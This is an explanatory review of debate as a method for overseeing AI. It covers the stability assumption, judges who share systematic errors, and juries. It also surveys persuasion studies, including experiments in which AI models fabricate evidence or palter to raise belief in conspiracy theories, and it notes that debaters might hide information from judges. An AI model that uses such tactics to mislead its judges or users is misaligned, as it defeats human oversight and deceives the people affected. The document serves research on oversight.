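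If Alice has only an unstable argument, she may lose even though she is right. The protocol still stops her from gaining by dishonesty, so a lack of stability can make it reject true claims but not accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step, to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. In a related proposal from 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters who combine many weak pieces of evidence should state their confidence in each, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if its advocate had overstated it.

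The guarantee covers average rewards over many debates, so the verdict in any one debate can still be wrong. These rewards are meant to train AI systems to answer truthfully. The guarantee also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every smaller question her argument raises. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem in the July 2026 version of their paper because an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly. They leave open how best to use the protocol with real language models.

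### Judges who share the same mistakes

All these protocols end with a verdict on a small claim, and the theorems assume that verdict is correct. If real judges make only random mistakes, a majority vote corrects most of them. When 11 judges each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right 99% of the time. But if one claim in five fools every judge, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, however many judges vote.

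Debate can make such systematic errors more damaging, because the debaters influence which claim the judge ends up checking. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human judge as a noisy oracle, which means a source that answers any question put to it but sometimes gets the answer wrong. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. (This ε is separate from the one in the definition of stability.)

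If ε is 1% of the questions people normally face, trained debaters may still lead the judge to strange questions that people seldom face, and most of these may fall within that 1%. The judge could then be wrong in most debates without breaking the assumption. Irving points out that researchers can at least find out which questions trained debaters raise by watching them debate. Researchers may have no good description of the questions people normally face.

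A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows successful lies clustering in this way. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing six pixels in total to a third program, the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. In debates where the liar had to commit to a wrong digit at the start, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate mostly involved 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

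Irving and colleagues think the rules were probably responsible. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest side could not point to a gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. Debate made this judge much more accurate overall, but the liars still exploited its weakness. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect something similar when developers train AI systems on human approval. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

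Irving's remedy is to let Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, overrule the judge on some questions. Bob first chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive the judge being wrong about any such set of questions.

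Suppose a town's street lights really did cut burglary, but Alice's only evidence is a chart of burglaries before and after the town installed them. Bob can mark questions about before-and-after charts, which people often misread, and Alice will lose. If she also has figures from a trial that lit randomly chosen streets, she can still win. Like the stability assumption, the rule favours arguments that rest on more than one piece of evidence. It protects the judge from errors nobody has located, as long as they affect no more than a share ε of questions. However, some true claims will fail because they have too little support.

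Bob can't write down his decision about every possible question, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Testing Cliff on a sample of questions would show whether he marked too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal beforehand, and Irving is not sure what happens when the debaters have limited ability.

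In a comment on the proposal, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could know what ε should be. Many of the questions that matter have no answer key to check the judge against. Irving suggested two ways to choose ε. Researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers from teams with more expertise and more time, which gives some idea of how often an ordinary judge is wrong, though he conceded that it is hard to know which questions to test. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work and then lower it a little. Irving considered this a poor option, although he expects developers to set many safety parameters this way. It would show how much protection is possible without stopping useful work, but the judge's real error rate might be higher than the chosen ε.

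Dai also worried that Bob would be too powerful in debates about narrow subjects. In his example, they debate whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule the judge on every relevant question. Alice would then struggle badly unless she could prove the answer without the judge's help. A lower ε would limit Bob, but it would also remove the protection against errors confined to a subject that small.

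The size of ε matters to anyone who wants to use debate in a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched such a case in 2025, combining theory with experimental evidence, and Irving notes that the sketch identifies systematic human error as a weak point. A safety case based on debate has to show that people will judge correctly often enough on the questions trained debaters bring to them, which a high average score on ordinary questions would not establish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that debaters might hide information in the smaller claims, and they say the sketch has many more gaps to fill.

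A judge can also be right about every small claim and still draw the wrong overall conclusion. Suppose a system passes ten safety tests, each of which would miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss the fault is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing debate protocols can deal with this, because the protocols have no good method for combining evidence whose errors are related.

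### What a jury can add

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that controlling AI is largely a problem about people, because developers rely on human judgements at every stage of training and oversight. They identify five bottlenecks, including biased judgement, limited attention and the difficulty of checking expert work. They want cognitive and social scientists to help find ways to make human judgements reliable enough. One candidate is a jury, but whether it can correct systematic errors depends on how widely its members share them.

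Suppose each juror is wrong about a fixed 10% of questions, independently of the others. A debater facing one juror can exploit any question in her 10%. To win a majority of three, he needs one of the 2.8% of questions that at least two jurors get wrong. With 11 jurors, he needs one of the 0.03% that at least six get wrong. In Irving's terms, the jury has a much smaller ε than its members do. Bob then needs to overrule fewer answers, and Alice can win with less support for her claim.

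Jurors who all make the same mistakes bring no such benefit, and most juries will be somewhere in between. *SLMJury* (2026), which compares small and large language models as judges, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's average error:

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

Here K is the number of jurors, e is how often each is wrong, and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.2, 11 jurors are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones, and a jury of any size is equivalent to at most five. The correlation may be high when the jurors are language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that such models share training data and methods, so their errors need not be independent.

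Voting can also make a jury less accurate on some questions. Suppose jurors are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, or 80% overall. A jury of 11 that votes by majority will be right 85% of the time overall, but only 25% of the time on the harder questions, because each juror is more likely to be wrong than right on them. A dishonest debater who can steer the dispute to one of those questions would do better against the jury than against a single juror.

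This is the theoretical argument for a diverse jury, whose members get different questions wrong. A statistician and a police officer might each miss something about the street lights that the other would see. But different backgrounds don't guarantee different errors. And under a simple majority rule, two jurors who miss a trick will outvote one who spots it.

Irving and colleagues suggest giving better judges more weight, and identifying them either by separate tests or by how often they agree with the majority. Using agreement is risky because it rewards judges who share the majority's mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute lists weighting people's judgements by their confidence as an open research problem. That would backfire if a trick made judges confidently wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides some experimental support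 for weighting, as human judges' accuracy rose from 46% to 65% with weighted voting.

How much a jury protects against rhetorical tricks depends on whether the same trick works on most people in the same debate. Liu and colleagues measured an average shift of 8.6 points, but that average could come from a few debates in which the trick fooled nearly everyone, or from a small effect on jurors in every debate. A majority vote could not correct the first, but it could often correct the second if most jurors still leaned towards the right answer.

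## Experiments on who resists a single persuader

A jury can pool its members' judgements, but someone still has to recognise a bad argument. Many persuasion experiments have no opposing speaker, so they show how far motivation, education and training protect a listener who has to find the flaws herself. In the street-light example, this is like a council meeting where only the salesman speaks.

### Listeners who care about the answer

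The best-known theory of who is persuaded by what is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about what a message claims. Someone with the motivation and ability to think hard takes the "central route" and judges the message by its arguments. Someone who is bored, distracted or unable to follow the subject takes the "peripheral route" and relies on cues such as the speaker's status or charm. The two routes are ends of a scale, and most people fall somewhere between them.

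In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested the idea on 145 University of Missouri students. The students heard a recorded argument that everyone should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Half read that the university might introduce the exam the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it might do so in ten years. Half believed the argument was based on a report by a local high school class, and half believed the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor.

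The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments. The strong version gave statistics and other data, for instance that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote, such as the example of the author's friend, who had taken one of these exams and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions contained eight arguments, were the same length and came from the same speaker.

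The table shows how much the students agreed with the proposal, on a scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Strong arguments, Carnegie | Strong arguments, high school | Weak arguments, Carnegie | Weak arguments, high school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

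When the exam might affect the students, strong arguments raised agreement by 1.1 units and the Carnegie name raised it by only 0.1. When it would not, the name raised agreement by 0.7 and the arguments by 0.3. Students with nothing at stake agreed slightly more with Carnegie's bad case than with the high school's good one, though that difference could easily be chance. Students with something at stake remembered no more of the arguments than the others, so they seem to have evaluated them more carefully rather than just listened more closely.

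This is good news about judges who care, but Petty and colleagues classed arguments as strong because they had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier group of students, not because they were true. The listeners sat in separate cubicles and couldn't check whether an exam had raised test scores anywhere, so a made-up statistic could have worked as well as a real one. Motivation therefore protects a listener against tricks that don't look like evidence, such as a famous name or a pleasant manner. It may make her more vulnerable to tricks that do, because she gives more weight to anything that looks like a fact. For example, a councillor who cares about burglary would ignore the salesman's expensive suit but take his claim of a 30% fall very seriously.

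Strong arguments also made the speaker seem more expert. Students who heard them rated his qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, against 4.9 for those who heard the weak ones. His supposed credentials made a smaller difference (6.8 against 5.7).

The number of arguments in a message can be either evidence or a cue. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), listeners with a stake in the issue changed their minds more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. Listeners without a stake were swayed by whether they liked the speaker, but not by the number of arguments. The first group seems to have been weighing the content, but Petty and colleagues point out that anyone can notice that a message has a lot of arguments without thinking about any of them, which is why they kept the number at eight.

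Some tricks affect attentive and inattentive people differently. In another 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker found that rhetorical questions made uninvolved listeners think more about a message but disrupted the thinking of involved ones. The finding that a personal stake makes people weigh messages fairly may also be less dependable than its fame suggests. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that studies of this effect have given somewhat unstable results. Its own two experiments gave some support to the idea that a stake has this effect only when people have few existing thoughts about the topic. A judge with a stake in the outcome and settled views about it may therefore think hard about the arguments but still weigh them unfairly.

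### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known evidence that education doesn't protect people comes from a hoax. In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor, called him Dr Fox, gave him an impressive fictitious biography and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Armstrong (1980) says the talk consisted of meaningless words, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. Fifty-five psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators heard it across three sessions, each with an hour for the talk and half an hour for discussion, so they could question him. They found him clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that the lecture was nonsense. Nine said they had read his publications (Kurtz, 2014, *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*).

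According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the researchers wanted to know whether an impressive enough lecturer could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something from meaningless content. Their evidence was thin. They had no control group, and the questionnaire asked for yes or no answers to statements that mostly flattered the speaker, so any tendency to agree would have raised the ratings. The audience was also educated in other subjects, and a psychiatrist who has never studied game theory has little to compare the lecture with.

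Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of university students and tried to eliminate the effect. They dropped the introduction that presented Dr Fox as a world authority, reversed the wording of the questions, and warned some students about the tendency to agree with any statement. They also showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. Every group still rated him favourably.

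Peer and Babad then asked the students whether they had learned anything, a question the 1973 questionnaire had left out. Almost all said no. The researchers conclude that the students enjoyed the lecture but it did not seduce them into believing they had learned from it. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

A debate judge who is asked which speaker was clearer or more impressive may therefore choose the equivalent of Dr Fox. The same judge might do better if asked what she now knows that bears on the answer. But the students may not have seen through him. Someone who found a lecture too advanced can say they learned nothing from it and still believe the lecturer was right. The students also didn't have to decide anything based on what he said.

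A lively delivery is not always a trick, since it can also help people learn. In a later experiment of this type, students rated entertaining lecturers higher and also did better on a test afterwards. But their ratings reflected how much a lecturer covered only when the lecturer was dull, so the entertaining delivery made them worse at noticing when a lecture had little content.

### Using skill selectively

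The Dr Fox audiences had no particular reason to want him to be right, but Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, studied people who did have a preferred answer. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it implied. In one version, 223 of the patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The patients did better without the cream, since 84% of those who didn't use it improved, compared with 75% of those who did. The cream looks successful because 223 is the biggest number in the table.

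People who were good with numbers got this right more often. The researchers then relabelled the same figures as a comparison of crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People now tended to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues suggest that working out the percentages takes effort, and that people who can do it are more likely to bother when they dislike what the table seems to show at first.

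The claim that skill makes this bias worse has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand looked for the pattern again in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023) and did not find it. Prior beliefs may also explain part of the gap without any bias, since somebody with good grounds for thinking that a gun ban works has a reason to double-check a table that suggests otherwise. Still, if the most numerate people are just as partisan as everyone else, numeracy doesn't protect them. They need somebody to make them do the second calculation when they are happy with the first, and an opponent in a debate has an incentive to do this.

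### Teaching people the tricks

Another approach is to teach people how manipulation works. Psychologists call this inoculation because, like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weakened dose of what they are meant to resist. In the online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players make up fake news using techniques such as emotional language and fake experts. Early studies reported that people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing.

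Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed data from five of these studies with methods that separate discrimination from response criterion. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the players had become more suspicious of all of them and no better at telling them apart. A judge who rejects more arguments of every kind after a warning about rhetorical tricks has changed in the same way.

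Inoculation researchers have replied with new experiments and a larger analysis. Leder and colleagues (2024) added exercises in which players judged examples and learned whether they were right, and found that this feedback improved discrimination. In a meta-analysis of more than 30 experiments, based on signal detection theory, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation improved discrimination on average without making people generally more suspicious. Sander van der Linden, a co-author of the meta-analysis, helped develop the games, though that is no reason to dismiss the result.

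The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the reanalysis covered two games, while the meta-analysis also included other kinds of training, such as short videos. Quite possibly, the early games mostly produced caution and better training, especially with feedback, does more. Feedback is plausibly what the early games lacked, because people who learn only to spot a technique will also distrust honest people who use it. Finding out when they were wrong can teach them how reliably the technique indicates dishonesty.

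Almost all of this work tests people on headlines or short posts, so much of the improvement might not carry over to judging a long argument from a persistent advocate.

### An AI that argues for conspiracy theories

AI models allow a direct test of whether truth has an advantage, because the same model can argue either side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. The participants then discussed the theory in writing with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it. The model was also allowed to make up evidence, except in the third experiment. An automated fact-check rated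 about nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points on average, and when it argued in favour, belief rose by 13.6. The standard version gave much the same result in the second experiment, with a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9. The difference between the fall and the rise was not statistically significant in either experiment. If the standard version argued for each side equally often, people would end up only about half a point closer to the truth on average.

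One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the model supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's estimate rose to 99%.

Participants in the first experiment also preferred the misleading AI. They rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory, and said it gave them more information they hadn't heard before. They considered the two AIs about equally unbiased. More than a quarter of the misleading AI's supporting claims were false, and its users had no obvious way to tell which ones.

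Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. So false arguments persuaded many people that there might be something in the theory, while true ones persuaded a smaller number to drop it more or less completely.

Corrections worked very well. After the conversation, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for the theory that the AI might have lied to them. A second AI, which had read the whole conversation, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. The participant who had been 99% sure about the chemicals dropped to 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also got a corrective conversation,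 and they stayed as sceptical as before. This suggests that corrections did more than make people doubt whatever they had just heard.

A correction like this is the closest thing in these experiments to an opponent's rebuttal, but it had advantages that a debater lacks. The researchers told the listener that the first speaker had probably been misleading, and the first speaker had no chance to answer. In a real debate, he could deny this and accuse his opponent of lying, and the judge would have to work out who was right.

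The other remedy was to restrict the speaker. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief fell by 11.0 points when the model argued against the theory, but rose by only 4.6 when it argued in favour. If both sides were equally common, people would end up about three points closer to the truth on average under this instruction. The rise was smaller partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it once it started listing facts. In the remaining conversations, it was still only 64% as persuasive as the unrestricted version.

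But truthful claims could still mislead. Even in the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The AI chose suggestive facts, left out the context and put true statements side by side to imply something false, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A judge who checked each claim separately would find nothing wrong. She would need to know what was missing, as in the economic models where an advocate hides documents.

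The fourth experiment compared four leading models from early 2026, with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

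The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracy theories and argued against them, so belief in them fell by 14.0 points instead of rising. Its refusal to mislead protected its audience, but people had little defence against the models that complied. Grok was about as persuasive as Claude, even though it made false claims at twice the rate.

Costello and colleagues also estimated how persuadable each participant was, measured as the gap between the effects of an AI arguing for the theory and one arguing against it. The gap ranged from 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter to 39.1 in the most persuadable. It was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of trust in AI, and narrower among frequent AI users. Education narrowed it by only 1.6 points, and political views made no reliable difference.

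A narrow gap doesn't necessarily show good judgement, though. Somebody who ignored everything the AI wrote would have no gap, while somebody who rejected all the false arguments but dropped a false theory after hearing the true ones would have a wide gap and look easy to persuade. The small effect of education may therefore mean that educated people are a little harder to move in either direction, which is a change of response criterion rather than better discrimination between true and false arguments.

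People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after conversations arguing against it, but rose by at most nine points after conversations arguing for it, whichever model they talked to. Costello and colleagues think people may take more care when they might spread something false, because doing so can damage their reputation. If so, a judge who has to defend her verdict publicly might be more cautious than one who just votes, but the posts were hypothetical and the experiment didn't ask anyone for a verdict.

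### Persuasion by quantity

If attentive listeners respond to evidence, a persuader who quickly produces a lot of it should do well with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to either a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

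Three groups of expert human persuaders took part. The first was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers chose the second group through a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 members of the public. The third group was professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations on the job.

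| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching and spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance, and no individual human reliably beat the AI.

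The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and made it wait about as long before replying, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

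Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Conversations in which people relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening were no more persuasive than conversations built around facts. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans.

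None of this proves that the number of claims was the cause. The limit on the AI also changed its speed and the length of its messages, and nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make a particular number of claims. If quantity does matter, there are at least three possible reasons. Each claim might add something, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or people might assume that a side with so much to say must be right. Petty and colleagues raised the last possibility about Chaiken's experiment. Only that one is clearly a rhetorical trick, since it is sensible to change your mind when you learn a lot of relevant facts.

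It stops being sensible if the facts are wrong, and the listeners were very bad at noticing when they were. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Dr Fox's students knew that they had learned nothing, but he gave them nonsense rather than plausible false facts.

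The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people relatively well informed about the topic (5.4 points) than among the less informed (7.0 points). This doesn't show how strongly well-informed people resisted persuasion overall. The topics were political questions without a right answer, so the experiments measured how far people's views moved, not whether they ended up further from the truth.

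When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had practically vanished. This is somewhat reassuring about public opinion in the long run, but less so about a judge who gives a verdict as soon as the arguments end. In the fourth experiment, people had to decide straight after the conversation how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7p, while the AI increased them by about 21p.

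A human opponent who gave one short reply to each of the AI's 37 claims would need nearly an hour at the pace in these experiments, but the conversations lasted about 14 minutes. Another AI could answer them all in time, but then the judge would have twice as much to read. Limiting both sides to short messages would remove the advantage of quantity, but it would also make short, attractive falsehoods harder to refute.

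## Experiments on judges and jurors in court

Anyone trying to persuade a court faces an opponent, rules that exclude some evidence, and sometimes a professional judge who has heard thousands of arguments. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested each of these protections, usually by giving judges or members of the public a short written case and varying one detail.

### Judges and the first answer that comes to mind

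Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, argue that trial judges mostly decide by intuition and sometimes override it with careful thought. At a conference in 2006, they gave Florida trial judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs five.

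The 252 judges who answered all three questions averaged 1.23 correct answers. Students had averaged 1.43 at Harvard, 1.18 at Michigan and 0.57 at Toledo. Only 28% of the judges solved the bat-and-ball puzzle, and 175 of the 181 who got it wrong gave the tempting answer, 10 cents. Judges who gave that answer thought 91% of their colleagues would solve the puzzle, while those who had solved it guessed 65%. Judges with more years on the bench did no better.

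Judges made similar mistakes with legal material, which is closer to a trial than puzzles at a conference are. In one problem, a barrel falls from a warehouse hoist and injures a passer-by, and the judges had to estimate how likely it was that carelessness caused the accident. Safety inspectors find that workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly, and that a carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, compared with 1% for a properly secured one. Out of 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 carelessly and 90 of those fall, while 999 of the other 99,900 also fall. The answer is 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%. About 40% of the federal magistrate judges who tried the problem chose the right range (0–25%), and about 40% chose the highest range (76–100%). They did relatively well, since fewer than 20% of doctors had solved a nearly identical medical problem. Even so, a lawyer who truthfully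 quoted only the 90% figure would have misled many of them.

Irrelevant numbers also influenced judges. Guthrie and colleagues asked them to set damages for a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm in a road accident. Some learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million at a failed settlement conference, while others learned only that he wanted a significant payment. The first group awarded an average of $2.21 million and the second $808,000. The medians were closer, at $1 million and $700,000, so a minority of very large awards accounts for much of the difference in the averages. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, because people start from the number they have just heard and adjust too little.

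A low number had the opposite effect. In a similar case, the defendant asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. All but two of the judges who ruled on this argument correctly rejected it, but their group's average award was $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 in a group that never heard it. The number seems to have influenced even judges who rejected the argument, so refuting a claim may not remove all of its influence.

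### Ignoring what they have heard

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested 265 judges and found that they struggled to ignore a settlement demand, a conversation between a lawyer and a client, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing. These details affected decisions even when the judges had themselves ruled them inadmissible. The results cast doubt on courts' common assumption that judges can put inadmissible evidence out of their minds even if jurors can't.

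Much of this information was relevant, though. The law excludes some evidence because it might mislead and some for other reasons, such as to let people speak freely to their lawyers. A judge who gives weight to a privileged conversation breaks a rule, but her verdict may be no less accurate. The result for the settlement demand is better evidence about rhetorical tricks, because a lawyer can demand any amount he likes.

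Jurors also find it hard to ignore what they have heard. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a meta-analysis which found that inadmissible evidence had a small but robust effect on verdicts even after a judge told jurors to disregard it. But the reason for excluding the evidence can matter. Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Kassin and Sommers in which mock jurors used evidence that a judge had excluded on due process grounds but ignored the same evidence when the judge had excluded it as unreliable. These jurors disobeyed the judge only when obeying would have deprived them of useful information, which is reasonable for someone trying to find the truth.

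Wistrich and colleagues conclude from the wider research that people are more likely to succeed in ignoring information if it is unemotional, if they don't need it to reach a sound decision, and if they have little else to think about. Destroying the information's credibility, or at least casting doubt on it, helps most. An opponent in a debate can do this, whereas an instruction to disregard the evidence may leave jurors believing it. Jurors can also overcorrect, and in another experiment by Sommers and Kassin, those who enjoyed thinking hard were more likely to do so.

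### Where legal training helps

Judges did resist some influences. In one experiment, a police officer smells what he takes to be methamphetamine near a parked car. Some judges had to decide whether to grant a warrant to search the boot. Others learned that he had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that day. They had to decide whether the search was legal, which depended on what he knew beforehand. In the first group, 24% found that he had sufficient grounds, compared with 28% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

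The same research programme found that knowing the outcome of an appeal strongly affected judges' views of how predictable it had been. Of the judges who learned that the appeal court had upheld a ruling, 81.5% thought upholding it had been the most likely result, compared with 28% of those who learned that the court had overturned it. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed law on police searches makes judges wary of their first reaction and gives them steps to follow. They also point out that judges had to make a legal ruling on the search but were asked to guess about the appeal.

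Political loyalties are another possible source of error. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested how 253 sitting judges, 800 members of the public, and samples of lawyers and law students interpreted statutes. In one problem, participants judged whether an officer had broken a disclosure law by alerting a family-counselling centre. The law was the same in both versions of the problem, but the centre's position on abortion differed. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52% of the public with egalitarian and individualist values said the officer had broken the law, as did 53% of those with hierarchical and communitarian values. When the centre opposed abortion, the two groups diverged, and the egalitarian group's figure rose to 60%.

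The judges were as divided as the public over climate change and legalising marijuana, but their readings of the statutes didn't follow those divisions. The lawyers showed the same resistance to bias, while the law students were only a little less biased than the public. Kahan and colleagues attribute the resistance to professional judgement acquired through legal training and experience. It may also be that less biased people are more likely to go on to practise law.

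The judges resisted political and cultural bias when they interpreted a law, but they still divided along the usual lines over the risks of climate change, which is a question of fact. The experiment tested only this kind of bias, so it is not evidence that they would resist a famous name or a large number. Such expertise can be narrow. Nearly all the judges who ruled on the $75,000 argument got the law right, but the number still affected the damages. A judge asked about the street lights might likewise interpret the council's contract impartially and still misread the burglary figures.

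### Checklists and other aids

If detailed rules help judges decide whether a search was legal, a checklist might help them with other decisions. Courts already use lists of factors, such as a four-factor test for whether a defendant's trial has taken too long. Guthrie and colleagues recommend wider use of checklists but did not test any on judges. Their best evidence comes from medicine, where a computerised reminder system reduced unsafe diagnostic work-ups from 45.2% to 32.7%. They warn that a badly designed list can lead judges to count the same consideration twice, and that judges sometimes look at only two or three of the factors.

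Requiring judges to give written reasons might also slow them down, but it doesn't suit every task. In one experiment that Guthrie and colleagues cite, people who had to give reasons made better estimates of the length of the Amazon but worse predictions of which advertisements others would like. Questions in factual debates are usually more like the one about the Amazon. Accountability to an audience can also make people more self-critical, provided that they know about it before deciding and believe the audience is well informed. They also must not know what the audience thinks, because a judge who knows which verdict it wants may just give that verdict.

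Judges would learn more from experience if they found out promptly when they were wrong. A judge who releases a defendant before trial, for example, may never learn whether he turned up for it. Guthrie and colleagues suggest recording such outcomes and having experienced judges from elsewhere review a sample of each judge's cases every two years.

They are most hopeful about dividing the work between two judges. If one handles settlement talks and the other sets the damages, the second never hears the $10 million demand and doesn't have to try to ignore it. However, using two judges per case would be expensive. It also works only when somebody can recognise the material as irrelevant in advance, which is much easier with a settlement demand than with a misleading interpretation of real figures.

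### Opposing experts and cross-examination

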